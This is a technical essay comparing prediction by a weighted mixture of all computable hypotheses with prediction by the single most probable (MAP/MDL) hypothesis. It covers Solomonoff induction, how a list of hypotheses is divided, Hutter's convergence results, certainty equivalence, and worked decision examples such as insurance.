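# Acting on a mixture of all computable hypotheses or on the single most probable one

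## Predicting with every hypothesis or with the most probable one

Sequence prediction is the problem of forecasting the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols before it. Many other problems of learning from experience, such as forecasting the weather, reduce to it. It is hard because any finite stretch of data fits many rules that give different forecasts. One standard policy is to average the forecasts of all the rules that fit, giving more weight to the more credible ones. The other is to forecast as if the single most credible rule were true.

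The two policies can produce opposite forecasts from the same beliefs and data. Comparing them draws on decision theory, algorithmic information theory (the study of the shortest program that produces a given string) and online learning, which studies predictors that make one forecast after another, often without assuming anything about where the data come from.

### One bit at a time

The data are bits, 0s and 1s, that arrive one at a time. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) defines a predictor as a function that takes any finite string of bits and returns a probability for each of the two possible next bits. After each new bit arrives, the predictor forecasts again from the longer string.

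In his earlier doctoral thesis, Sterkenburg illustrates the problem with the nine-bit string 010011000. If the pattern is one 0 and one 1, then two of each, then three of each, the next bit is 1. If the blocks instead double in size (one of each, two of each, four of each), the next bit is 0. Both rules fit all nine bits, so the data don't distinguish between them until the tenth.

The thesis also discusses an objection to the whole set-up, which is that scientists want true theories and not just good forecasts. Someone who wants a theory eventually has to choose one, but this isn't necessary in the prediction task, where only the forecasts count.

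### What a computable hypothesis is

The simplest kind of hypothesis is a program that takes no input and prints an endless sequence of bits. One example is a program that prints 1 forever, and another is a program that prints the binary digits of π. Each is a deterministic hypothesis because it predicts exactly one sequence.

A bent coin needs something looser. In general a hypothesis h is a rule that gives every finite string x a number h(x), the probability that the sequence begins with x. The numbers have to fit together: h is 1 for the empty string, and for every x

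h(x0) + h(x1) = h(x),

where x0 and x1 are x with one more bit on the end. Mathematicians call such a rule a probability measure, and it is computable if some program can calculate h(x) for any x. For a fair coin h(x) is 2^−n for every string of n bits. The probability that h gives to a 1 after x is h(1 | x) = h(x1) / h(x). A program that prints a fixed sequence is a special case, with h(x) = 1 when x is an initial stretch of that sequence and h(x) = 0 otherwise, so a single definition covers both kinds.

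Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing more, and no general procedure can identify them all in advance. Theorists therefore allow semimeasures, for which h(x0) + h(x1) can be less than h(x). The difference is the probability that nothing follows x.

### Weights before and after the data

Every program is a finite text, so there are only as many computable hypotheses as there are whole numbers, and it is possible to give each one a prior weight w(h) above zero while keeping the total at or below 1. The usual choice in this literature goes by length. A program p that is ℓ(p) bits long gets

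w(p) = 2^−ℓ(p),

which is the chance of spelling out p by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A 10-bit program gets about one thousandth, a 20-bit program about one millionth. (For the total to stay within 1, no program may be the beginning of another, since otherwise the same run of tosses would count twice.) For a probabilistic hypothesis, Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, uses 2^−K(h), where K(h) is the length of the shortest program that specifies h, its Kolmogorov complexity.

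Hutter also derives this preference for short programs from treating programs of the same length equally. For some large length L, he treats all 2^L programs of exactly L bits as equally likely. A rule that takes 10 bits to state appears in 2^(L−10) of them, because the remaining bits are padding that can take any value. A 20-bit rule appears in 2^(L−20), so the shorter rule gets 1,024 times the weight of the longer one.

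Program length depends on the programming language. Switching from one language to another changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, the size of a translator. Sterkenburg finds this limit less reassuring than others often do, because a suitable choice of languages can make the difference for a particular string as large as one likes.

Once data x have come in, Bayes' rule turns prior weights into posterior weights:

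w(h | x) = w(h) · h(x) / M(x), where M(x) = Σ w(h) · h(x).

The sum runs over all hypotheses, and a hypothesis h is consistent with the data x if h(x) is above zero. Li and Vitányi (1992) observe in *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity* that the data either follow from a deterministic hypothesis, so that h(x) = 1, or refute it, so that h(x) = 0. The deterministic hypotheses that fit the data therefore keep their relative weights. If one program starts with twice the weight of another and both fit the first million bits, it still has exactly twice the weight afterwards.

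Probabilistic hypotheses can change rank as data arrive. Suppose "fair coin" starts with weight 2^−3 and "only 1s" with 2^−5. Each 1 halves the product w(h) · h(x) for "fair coin" and leaves the product for "only 1s" unchanged. After two 1s, the products are equal. After ten, the product for "only 1s" is 256 times larger, but a single 0 would then rule that hypothesis out permanently.

### The two rules

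The mixture forecasts with the posterior-weighted average:

M(1 | x) = Σ w(h | x) · h(1 | x).

This equals M(x1) / M(x), so one may average the hypotheses' probabilities for whole strings first and condition afterwards, or update the weights first and then average the forecasts. (With semimeasures one divides by M(x0) + M(x1) instead, so that the two forecasts add up to 1.)

The MAP rule, short for maximum a posteriori, looks for the hypothesis with the largest posterior weight, the MAP hypothesis ĥ, and forecasts with that alone:

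ĥ = the h that maximises w(h) · h(x); forecast ĥ(1 | x).

M(x) drops out because it is the same for every h. The predictor repeats the search after every bit, so ĥ may change. Ties need a convention, such as choosing the hypothesis that comes earlier in a fixed list. Taking the negative base-2 logarithm turns maximizing the product w(h)h(x) into minimizing the sum −log w(h) − log h(x). The first term is the number of bits for describing the hypothesis, and the second is the number of bits for describing the data using that hypothesis. Choosing the h with the smallest total is the principle of minimum description length (MDL). This gives the same hypothesis as the MAP rule when the code lengths match the prior weights.

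When the hypotheses are deterministic, the MAP predictor ranks them by prior weight, follows the top one until a bit contradicts it, and then moves to the next one that fits the data so far. If each program counts as one hypothesis and shorter programs get more weight, the predictor always follows the shortest program that fits, though dividing up the hypotheses differently can change which one ranks first.

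In his thesis, Sterkenburg describes a similar but more cautious procedure. His predictor gives the top sequence's next bit a probability of 1 − 2^−i, where i is the number of rounds the sequence has spent at the top. Keeping this probability below 1 avoids infinite log loss. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that occurred, so it is infinite if that probability was 0. If ĥ is deterministic, the plain MAP rule gives its predicted bit probability 1 and incurs infinite loss if the other bit occurs.

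### An example with three hypotheses

Suppose three deterministic hypotheses have survived the data so far.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 |

A has the largest weight, so the MAP rule uses only A and predicts 1 with probability 1. The mixture gives 1 a probability of 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.4, and gives 0 a probability of 0.6.

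A is the most probable hypothesis, but 0 is the most probable next bit because B and C both predict it, and their weights add up to 0.6. B and C may be quite different rules that diverge a few bits later, but that doesn't affect the forecast of this bit. The MAP rule chooses A because it compares A's weight of 0.4 with the 0.3 of each rival separately, just as a candidate with 40 per cent of the vote can beat two like-minded rivals who split the other 60.

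The effect can arise with ordinary weights. If the surviving programs are one 10-bit program that continues with 1 and three 11-bit programs that continue with 0, the length prior gives them posterior weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which produce the same pair of forecasts.

If the bit is 1, it rules out B and C and leaves A with all the weight. From then on the two rules make the same predictions, as long as these are the only hypotheses. If the bit is 0, it rules out A and leaves B and C with a weight of 0.5 each, so the MAP rule has to break a tie between two hypotheses that it was not following before.

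The MAP rule differs from drawing a hypothesis at random according to posterior weight and acting on it, though both act on one hypothesis at a time. The MAP rule picks A every time, whereas a random draw picks A 40 per cent of the time and so predicts 0 in the other 60 per cent. Over many draws, the frequencies of the random method's predictions match the mixture's probabilities. The mixture itself involves no chance. It assigns probability 0.4 to a 1, so someone who had to predict a single bit from it would always choose 0.

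### Epicurus, Ockham and Solomonoff

Writers on induction often trace the two attitudes to two philosophers some fifteen centuries apart. In his *Letter to Pythocles*, on risings, settings and eclipses, the Greek Epicurus holds that we should keep every explanation that agrees with what we see. Li and Vitányi report his reasons as being that several explanations are precise enough for human happiness, and that to prefer one when others fit equally well would be to "abandon physical inquiry and resort to myth". His Roman follower Lucretius gave the example of a corpse seen from far off. The man may have died by the sword, of cold, of illness or by poison, and one can be sure of naming the right cause only by listing them all.

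Keeping every explanation that fits the evidence is incomplete advice for forecasting. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a watch that reads one o'clock. It may be one o'clock, or it may be three and the watch is two hours slow, or it may be ten in the morning and a friend has set the watch forward as a joke. All of these explanations fit the reading, and if they all deserved equal belief, the watch would be useless. Keeping every explanation also leaves open what to predict when the explanations lead to different predictions.

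The medieval philosopher William of Ockham represents the other attitude, that entities should not be multiplied beyond necessity. Later readers have generally taken this to mean that one should choose the simplest theory that fits. Li and Vitányi illustrate the appeal with a small machine-learning problem. A device accepts strings of one, three, five and nine zeros and rejects the empty string and strings of two and six zeros. Storing that list would not help predict what the device does with seven zeros. The smallest machine that fits the data accepts odd numbers of zeros, which gives a prediction for every length.

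They also retell a story in which the razor fails. A girl on her first train journey bites into her first banana as the train enters a tunnel. The train is in daylight at her second bite and in another tunnel at her third, and the pattern continues all the way to Pittsburgh. She concludes that every odd bite of a banana makes you blind and every even bite cures it. Her theory is short and fits everything she saw, but most readers would presumably want her to keep at least one other theory in mind.

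A razor that ranks theories without discarding the lower-ranked ones avoids some of this. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine Fred, who walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3 and expects the next to be 4. His companion Scott already knows that it is 5. Scott should become more confident that the numbers follow the primes, but he may still think it more likely that the street has ordinary numbering and the 4 is missing for some reason. He can keep both ideas and be more confident in one than the other.

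Ray Solomonoff, the American founder of algorithmic information theory, made this exact. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, put forward four models of induction, with few rigorous results by his own account. One of them is a Bayesian scheme whose priors depend on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer able to run any program, produce the data. Solomonoff (2013), in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, much of which he had presented at a workshop in 1984, gives the construction in a few lines. The machine reads its input in one direction only and writes its output in one direction only, so it can never take back a bit. Feed it coin tosses. The prior probability of a string x is the probability that the output begins with x:

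P(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum includes each program only up to the point where it has output all of x, so it doesn't count any sequence of tosses twice. The probability that the next bit is 1 is P(x1) / (P(x0) + P(x1)).

This is the Solomonoff mixture. The sum contains only deterministic programs, but Hutter notes that, up to a constant factor, it equals the mixture over all probabilistic hypotheses and semimeasures with weights 2^−K(h), because each of those is an average of deterministic ones. The sum follows Epicurus's principle by keeping every program that fits the data, and the exponent follows Ockham's razor by giving shorter programs more weight. The MAP rule can use the same exponent and keep only the largest term, so Ockham's razor can be used to defend either rule.

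Solomonoff favored keeping every hypothesis. Solomonoff (2009) listed the many explanations his method gives of the data among its merits, and considered it harmless in practice that no program can compute the full mixture. Sterkenburg doubts that favoring short programs contributes much. The mixture's forecasts converge on those of any computable hypothesis that generates the data, and the proof needs only that M(x) is at least w(h) · h(x) for every h. That inequality holds for any positive weights, whether or not they favor short programs, because the sum includes every hypothesis.

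## What counts as one hypothesis

Both rules start from a list of weighted hypotheses, so someone has to decide what counts as one entry. The MAP rule's forecast depends on that decision, but the mixture's forecast doesn't, as long as a new list divides the old weights among its entries.

### Splitting one hypothesis into three

Suppose two hypotheses have survived the data. H1 has a posterior weight of 0.4 and predicts that the next bit is 1. H2 has a weight of 0.6 and predicts 0. H2 fixes every bit except two, a million places ahead, for which it gives 00, 01 and 10 a probability of 1/3 each. Another forecaster with the same beliefs might split H2 into three hypotheses, H2a, H2b and H2c, one for each case, with a weight of 0.2 each.

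| List of hypotheses | Weights | MAP forecast | Mixture's probability of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1, H2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| H1, H2a, H2b, H2c | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |

The two forecasters have seen the same data, and every finite string has the same probability under both of their lists. Yet one forecaster's MAP forecast is 0 with certainty, while the other's is 1 with certainty.

For every string x,

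0.6 · H2(x) = 0.2 · H2a(x) + 0.2 · H2b(x) + 0.2 · H2c(x).

The mixture adds up these products, so splitting one into three doesn't change the total. The MAP rule compares them one at a time, and splitting a hypothesis into n equal versions leaves each with only one nth of the weight. If a hypothesis leaves enough of the future open, it can be split into so many versions that none of them is the most probable hypothesis. A deterministic hypothesis can't be split this way, although several programs may print its sequence and one could list each of them separately. Merging has the opposite effect. In the earlier example with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the MAP forecast would have been 0 if B and C had counted as one hypothesis.

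A related problem arises in automated diagnosis, where researchers look for the best explanation of observed symptoms. They use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain variables depend on one another. Chajewska and Halpern (2013), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, describe a common approach, which is to choose the most probable state of the world given the evidence. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's version, an explanation must specify the world completely, so the possibilities are divided as finely as they can be. Yuan, Lim and Lu (2014), in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, object that such explanations often contain too many variables, since a patient almost never has more than a few diseases at once. *Algorithms for Irrelevance-Based Partial MAPs* (2013) calls the general difficulty the overspecification problem. Extra detail can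 also change which explanation is most probable. Suppose a patient has influenza with probability 0.8 and a cold with probability 0.2. If the network distinguishes 100 equally probable strains of influenza, each strain has probability 0.008, and the cold becomes the most probable explanation.

### When the weights are assigned afresh

The mixture stays the same only if the new entries divide the weight of the hypothesis they replace. If every hypothesis on the list gets equal weight instead, H1 and H2 start with 1/2 each, and each of the four hypotheses gets 1/4 after the split. The mixture's probability of a 0 then rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

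Hutter gives a less artificial example. An observer records whether ravens are black, and treats every possible proportion of black ravens as equally credible. If she instead records whether they are black, white or coloured, and treats every combination of the three proportions as equally credible, she gives small proportions of black ravens more weight than large ones. Her probability that the first raven is black then falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

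He claims that universal prediction, with its weights of 2^−K(h), escapes this. Let f be a rule that assigns each hypothesis g on a fine list to a hypothesis h on a coarse one. The claim is that

Σ 2^−K(g), over all g with f(g) = h, equals 2^−K(h) up to a constant factor.

Therefore, if a short program can compute f, a forecaster who forgets the old weights and assigns new ones by length after regrouping gets the old totals back, up to a multiplicative constant.

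The proof bounds the sum from both sides. The sum can't be much smaller than 2^−K(h), because a short program can take h and search for the first g that f maps to h, so the shortest program for that g is at most a constant number of bits longer than the shortest program for h. The sum can't be much larger either, because the group totals are weights that add up to at most 1 and that a program can approximate from below, and no such set of weights exceeds the length-based weights by more than a constant factor.

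The first half of this argument helps the MAP rule somewhat, because it means that a single member always carries at least a fixed fraction of its group's weight. Under the length prior, nobody can cut H2 into equal pieces at will. A version with a peculiarity at bit 1,000,000 needs extra program length to describe it, so it gets less weight than a plain version. But the fraction might be a half or a thousandth. For the MAP forecast to survive in the example above, one version of H2 would have to keep more than two thirds of H2's weight, since it has to beat 0.4 out of 0.6. The theorem doesn't guarantee that. Hutter lists the constant factors among the problems of his approach. They can also shift the mixture's forecast when the weights are reassigned, but they change its odds by a bounded factor, whereas the MAP forecast can jump from one certainty to the other.

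### Deterministic programs or probability distributions

The most important distinction is between deterministic programs, which print one fixed sequence, and hypotheses that give probabilities. Someone tosses a fair coin 1,000 times and records the results as bits. If the list contains only deterministic programs, the MAP rule needs one that reproduces all 1,000 bits, and such a program is almost always about as long as the data. There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program that short. The selected program gives no information about the next toss, yet it assigns probability 1 to one outcome. It will be wrong about half the time, and its first mistake will make its log loss infinite.

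If the hypotheses also include probability distributions, "fair coin" is a single short hypothesis that gives heads a probability of 1/2 on every toss, and its description stays the same length however many tosses are observed.

The two kinds of hypothesis differ in weight by less than one might expect. Suppose the description of "fair coin" takes c bits. After n tosses, its prior weight times the probability it gives the data is 2^−c · 2^−n. A program that lists the n results is n bits long, plus some overhead, and gives the data probability 1, so its product is also roughly a constant times 2^−n. In the discussion under *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, a web forum post, one participant calls this an "inconvenient competition" between short programs that encode a distribution and longer ones that hard-code the random bits. The coin hypothesis gains the advantage in the long run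 because a listing program has to mark where its list ends before it can print anything else. For most n, this takes at least about log₂ n more bits. At 1,000 tosses, that is about 10 bits, or a factor of about 1,000 in favor of the coin.

### Why the two mixtures agree

The choice between programs and distributions hardly matters for the mixture, since the two versions agree up to a constant factor. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, give a short proof that also explains why they agree.

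A universal machine reads its program in two parts. The first part is a header that identifies a particular machine to imitate, and the rest is the input for that machine. Group all the programs by header, and let ℓ(i) be the length of the header for machine i. The sum over programs becomes

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(i) · λᵢ(x), over all machines i,

where λᵢ(x) is the probability that machine i, with coin tosses as its input, produces output that begins with x. Each λᵢ is itself a hypothesis that gives probabilities (in general a semimeasure), and every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below arises from some machine in this way. The sum over programs was therefore a weighted sum over distributions all along, with short headers getting more weight.

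"Fair coin" corresponds to the machine that copies its input to its output. Its programs consist of a copying header followed by the bits to print. After n tosses, the remaining programs are those whose printed bits begin with the n observed bits. Each program determines the next bit, but half of the possible continuations begin with a 0 and half with a 1, so the family as a whole gives each outcome a probability of 1/2. Another comment on *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* extends the idea to physics by treating quantum mechanics as an opening shared by many programs, which turns the random bits that follow into observations with the right frequencies.

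Wood and colleagues also prove the stronger result that the two constructions produce exactly the same set of priors (leaving aside the empty string). For any universal machine, there are weights on distributions that reproduce its M(x) exactly. Conversely, given the weights, they build a machine by assigning each distribution a set of headers whose values of 2^−length add up to its weight. The machine reads a header and then simulates the machine for that distribution. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) strengthens the result by fixing the list of distributions in advance, so that only the weights have to vary. If someone picks the machine and the weights independently, the two priors may agree only up to a constant factor.

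The MAP rule has no such equivalence. If the entries are programs, the most probable one after 1,000 tosses is a long program that makes one prediction, but if they are distributions, the whole copying family counts as one entry.

### Predicting from the shortest program alone

Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, worked out what happens to a predictor that keeps only the largest term of Solomonoff's sum. The monotone complexity Km(x) is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x, and the largest term is m(x) = 2^−Km(x). The predictor gives the next bit b the value

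m(b | x) = m(xb) / m(x) = 2^−(Km(xb) − Km(x)).

One-part MDL compares the shortest program for the data followed by 0 with the shortest program for the data followed by 1, and favors the bit whose program is shorter. It is called one-part because a single program encodes the data, with no separate description of a distribution. The values it gives the two bits needn't add up to 1. If both extensions have programs as short as the data's own, both bits get the value 1.

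Suppose first that the source is a program that prints a fixed sequence. Hutter proves that the value for the bit that actually comes next differs from 1 at most Km times, where Km is the length of the shortest program for the whole sequence. This is because Km(x) is a whole number that never decreases as x grows, and it rises by at least 1 each time the value falls below 1. If the shortest program is 500 bits long, this can happen at most 500 times. The Solomonoff mixture doesn't satisfy this bound.

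The value for the wrong bit also has to fall, because a predictor could give the right bit a high value simply by giving every bit the value 1. Hutter's guarantee for the wrong bit is much weaker. The value converges to zero, but the general bound on the sum of the wrong values is 2^Km. For the sequence with a 500-bit program, this bound would allow the wrong bit to have the value 1 at each of the first 2^500 steps. Hutter also derives a bound of Km³ times a constant, but the constant depends on the machine and can be exponentially large.

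He shows with an example that this can happen. On the machine he constructs, one program of s bits prints 0 forever. All but one of the other s-bit strings are programs that print some number of zeros and then a 1, with a different number for each program. The remaining string is reserved as a header for ordinary programs, which keeps the machine universal. Suppose the true sequence is all zeros. At each of the first 2^s − 2 steps, one s-bit program continues with 0 and another continues with 1. Both possible next bits therefore get the value 1, and the forecast depends on how the tie is broken. If s = 64 and every tie is broken in favor of 1, the predictor makes about 18 billion billion mistakes on a string of zeros.

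The mixture handles the same machine easily. At any given step, only one of the surviving s-bit programs predicts a 1, and until near the end an enormous number of others predict a 0. The probabilities that the mixture gives to the wrong bit add up to about s · ln 2, which is 44 for s = 64. This is a more extreme version of the splitting example, with the weight spread over a great many hypotheses that agree about the next bit but diverge at different later steps. Hutter's machine is contrived, though an ordinary program needs only a 64-bit header to run on it. He leaves open whether a more natural universal machine avoids the problem.

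When the source is random, the predictor may never converge to the true probabilities. Program lengths are whole numbers, so m(b | x) can only be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Rescaling the two values to add up to 1 leaves only forecasts of the form 1/(1 + 2^z) for an integer z, such as 1/5, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5. If a bent coin gives 1 with probability 5/12, the nearest available forecasts are 1/3 and 1/2. Both are off by 1/12, so the error never falls below 1/12, however much data the predictor sees.

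On some machines, the predictor doesn't settle on a forecast of 1/2 for a fair coin, even though that forecast is available. Hutter describes a machine that copies its input but holds back each run of 1s until a 0 arrives. Any string that ends in 1 takes one more bit to describe than the same string with its last bit changed to 0, so the forecast for a 1 stays at 1/3. Suppose the loss is 1 for wrongly predicting 0 and 2/3 for wrongly predicting 1. The predictor always chooses 0 and loses 1/2 per toss on average, while someone who knew the coin was fair would choose 1 and lose 1/3. The result still holds with high probability when Hutter extends the machine to make it universal.

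These failures are surprising because, on a random sequence from any computable distribution, m(x) and M(x) stay within a constant factor of each other forever. But a forecast is the ratio of two such numbers, and an error of a constant factor in either one is enough to make the forecast wrong. Hutter points out that Paul Vitányi and Ming Li wrongly inferred from the closeness of m and M that choosing the bit with the highest m is asymptotically as good as choosing the truly most probable bit.

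A simpler version is the plain MAP rule over programs, which follows the shortest program that fits the data. Its forecasts are all 0 or 1, so they can't converge to any probability in between. Hutter did not check how the rule performs on deterministic sources.

### Choosing a sensible class

A defender of the MAP rule can say that all of these examples use badly drawn lists of hypotheses. Nobody lists a separate hypothesis for every possible sequence of coin tosses, and no doctor treats 100 strains of influenza as rival explanations. When the hypotheses are real alternatives, acting on the most probable one is reasonable.

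Replacing programs with distributions fixes the failure on random sources, since Hutter reports from his work with Jan Poland that two-part MDL, which selects one distribution, does converge to the truth, though slowly. He doesn't claim that one-part MDL fails on sequences that occur in practice, and he thinks modest extra assumptions about the source might be enough to make it work. When the class comes from outside knowledge, such as knowing that a box contains coins of three different biases, there is no real dispute about what counts as one hypothesis.

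Treating hypotheses as distributions doesn't prevent splitting, though. H2 was already a distribution, and "fair coin" is the average of two other distributions, one in which the millionth toss is certain to be 1 and one in which it is certain to be 0, with every other toss fair in both. A simple class of hypotheses doesn't guarantee fast learning either. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2004) considers classes that contain only coins of fixed bias, and finds that MDL's general error bound is still exponentially larger than the mixture's, although the bound is small for some important classes of this kind.

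One could also repair the list by merging its entries. Shimony (2013), in *Relevant Explanations*, lets an explanation treat several values of a variable as one, especially when they form a natural type of event. That would merge the 100 strains back into "influenza". He concedes that the resulting explanations can still be unstable, and suggests a looser test of which variables are irrelevant. Chajewska and Halpern, criticizing a different definition of explanation, argue that anyone who restricts the permitted explanations must say where the restrictions come from. It seems fair to ask the same about natural types. The answer may be obvious to a doctor, but it isn't for a predictor that considers all computable hypotheses, because every way of grouping them that a program can carry out is itself just one more program.

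Merging only hypotheses that agree forever would be less arbitrary, but it would leave H2a, H2b and H2c separate, and no general procedure can determine whether two programs print the same sequence. Merging hypotheses that agree for the next hundred bits would merge the three again, but someone would have to choose that horizon. With a horizon of one bit and deterministic hypotheses, there are two groups, one predicting 0 and the other predicting 1, so the MAP rule always picks the more probable bit. To do so, it has to add up the weights of all the hypotheses in each group, which is the same sum that the mixture computes, and it has to regroup the hypotheses after every bit.

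## Single decisions: when the two rules agree and when they differ

Two people with different forecasts can make the same decision. Someone who thinks rain is 60 per cent likely and someone who is certain of it will probably both take an umbrella. Whether the choice of rule matters therefore depends on the payoffs as well as the forecasts.

### Both rules as choices of action

Let u(a, o) be the utility of action a when the outcome is o, meaning a number for how good the result is. If hypothesis h is true, the expected utility of a is

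U(a | h) = Σ h(o | x) · u(a, o), over all outcomes o.

The mixture rule takes the action that maximises Σ w(h | x) · U(a | h), the weighted average of U(a | h) over all hypotheses. The MAP rule takes the action that maximises U(a | ĥ). The outcome may be the next bit or a longer stretch of the sequence.

For the mixture, averaging the utilities gives the same result as averaging the forecasts first, because both equal Σ M(o | x) · u(a, o). Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* covers both rules with one formula, in which the predictor takes the action with the smallest expected loss under an arbitrary probability distribution ρ. Setting ρ = M gives the mixture rule, and setting ρ = ĥ gives the MAP rule. Hutter assumes that the action does not affect the sequence.

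When there are only two outcomes and two actions, the formula reduces to a threshold. Let c₁ be the cost of acting on a 1 when the bit turns out to be 0, and c₀ the cost of the opposite mistake. The predictor should act on a 1 if its probability is at least

γ = c₁ / (c₁ + c₀).

If both mistakes cause the same loss, γ is 1/2 and the predictor acts on the more probable bit. If wrongly acting on a 1 causes nine times the loss of wrongly acting on a 0, γ is 0.9.

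### When the rules must agree

The two rules choose the same action if there are two outcomes, both mistakes are equally bad, every hypothesis is deterministic, and the MAP hypothesis has a weight above 1/2.

To prove this, let b be the bit that ĥ predicts. The MAP rule gives b probability 1 and acts on it. The mixture gives b a probability equal to the total weight of all hypotheses that predict b. That total includes the weight of ĥ, which is more than 1/2. The threshold is 1/2, so the mixture acts on b too.

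The result can fail if any one of the last three conditions is dropped. In the earlier example with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, no hypothesis has a weight above one half, and the rules choose different bits. The rules can also differ when the hypotheses are probabilistic. Suppose one hypothesis has weight 0.6 and assigns probability 0.55 to a 1, and the other has weight 0.4 and assigns it probability 0. The MAP rule acts on a 1, but the mixture gives a 1 a probability of only 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 and acts on a 0. If one error is worse than the other, so that the threshold for acting on a 1 is 0.9, a deterministic hypothesis of weight 0.8 that predicts a 1 may not be enough to make the mixture act on it.

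The two rules agree, whatever the posterior weights are, when the task is to name the true hypothesis and the payoff is 1 for the right name and 0 for any other. The expected payoff for naming a hypothesis is then its posterior weight, so someone who averages over all the hypotheses will also name the MAP hypothesis. A scientist who wants a true theory and not just good forecasts is in a similar position, except that scientists usually value a theory that is nearly right, which this payoff doesn't reward.

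For other payoffs, one can work out how much weight is enough. Suppose that if ĥ is true, the MAP rule's action beats a rival action by at least Δ, and that under every other hypothesis the rival is better by at most R. If ĥ has weight w, the mixture's expected advantage for the MAP rule's action is at least wΔ − (1 − w)R. The mixture therefore prefers that action to the rival whenever

w / (1 − w) > R / Δ.

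The odds on the most probable hypothesis must exceed the possible loss from trusting it divided by the gain if it is right.

### Certainty equivalence

A well-known theorem in economics shows that a planner can replace an uncertain quantity with its mean and still choose the best action. The theorem does not support the MAP rule, because the mean depends on every hypothesis.

The simplest case takes two lines. A paint factory makes a cans, demand turns out to be D, and the penalty is the square of the difference. If the mixture's forecast of demand has mean m and variance v, the expected penalty is

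E(a − D)² = (a − m)² + v.

The planner's choice affects only the first term, so the best output is a = m. The variance adds the same loss whatever the planner outputs.

Suppose three hypotheses predict demand of 100, 200 and 300 cans, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The MAP rule gives 100. The mean is 190, which none of the hypotheses predicts. The expected penalty is 6,900 for making 190 cans and 15,000 for making 100.

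The theorem extends this to plans over several periods. *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (Theil, 1957) showed that, under certain conditions, the best first-period action is the same as if every uncertain quantity were equal to its mean. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Theil credited the original theorem, published in 1956, to Herbert Simon and claimed only the generalization.

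Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, set out the conditions: the payoff in each period is quadratic, the equations that carry one period into the next are linear, and the random disturbances are Gaussian (bell-curve) with mean zero. The planner first solves the problem as if the future were known, then replaces the unknown values with the best forecasts. The amount of noise affects the planner's expected payoff but not the decision rule. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, an online lecture with code, checks this for 80 noise levels in a small example. The planner responds equally strongly to the current state at every level, while the loss due to noise grows.

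The mean of a Gaussian quantity is also its most probable value, so in this setting a planner who used the most probable future value would do just as well. But in Simon's and Theil's theory the planner knows the model and is uncertain only about disturbances within it, whereas the choice between the mixture and the MAP rule arises because several models fit.

Hansen and Sargent also consider a planner who doubts the model but, instead of weighting the alternatives, prepares for the worst model in a set. The same two steps still work, but the forecasts now come from a deliberately distorted model. The planner again acts as if a single model were true, but chooses that model for its unfavorable predictions, whether or not it is probable.

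Outside these conditions, even the mean can be a poor guide. Malinvaud (1969), in *First Order Certainty Equivalence*, notes that the exact theorem needs quadratic payoffs and linear relations between the planner's instruments and their results. An approximate version holds if the functions are merely differentiable. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* give an example with two possible actions. An unknown number is −1 with probability 1 − ε and 1/ε − 1 otherwise, so its mean is 0. The best action has an expected cost of 1. The action that would be best if the number were 0 has an expected cost of 3 − 4ε, almost three times as much when ε is small.

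### Disagreement at 99 per cent confidence

A homeowner has two hypotheses. One, with weight 0.99, predicts no loss this year. The other, with weight 0.01, predicts a loss of 1,000. Full insurance costs 5. All amounts are in units of utility.

| Action | Cost if no loss | Cost if loss | Expected cost, mixture | Expected cost, MAP rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insure | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Don't insure | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |

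An agent using the mixture buys insurance, while one using the MAP rule doesn't. Going without insurance gains 5 if the leading hypothesis is right and loses 995 if it is wrong. By the earlier inequality, the agent using the mixture would decline insurance only if the odds on the leading hypothesis exceeded 995/5 = 199, a weight above 0.995, and the odds here are only 99.

The MAP rule would decline at any price above zero, even if the possible loss were a million. For any weight below 1, a large enough loss would make the two rules disagree, though utilities with no upper limit cause separate problems for the mixture.

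The MAP rule leads to too much caution about as easily as too little, because an agent following it treats the predictions of the most probable hypothesis as certain. If the loss hypothesis had a weight of 0.51, the agent would pay up to 1,000 for insurance that is worth 510 under the mixture.

A defender could also object to how the example divides the hypotheses. If the homeowner has just one hypothesis, that houses like this one suffer such a loss with probability 0.01 a year, the MAP rule computes an expected loss of 10 and insures. Most people who insure a house are probably in this position, because they rely on known accident rates. But the homeowner faces the same danger whether the one per cent chance of loss is part of the hypothesis or is the chance that the hypothesis is false, and the MAP rule counts it only in the first case.

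### What a test is worth

Suppose an inspector can tell the homeowner which of the two hypotheses is true, and insurance will still be available afterwards. Without an inspection, a homeowner who acts on the mixture buys insurance for 5. With an inspection, the homeowner has a 99 per cent chance of learning that the house is safe and paying nothing, and a 1 per cent chance of having to buy insurance for 5. The average payment falls from 5 to 0.05, so the inspection is worth 4.95.

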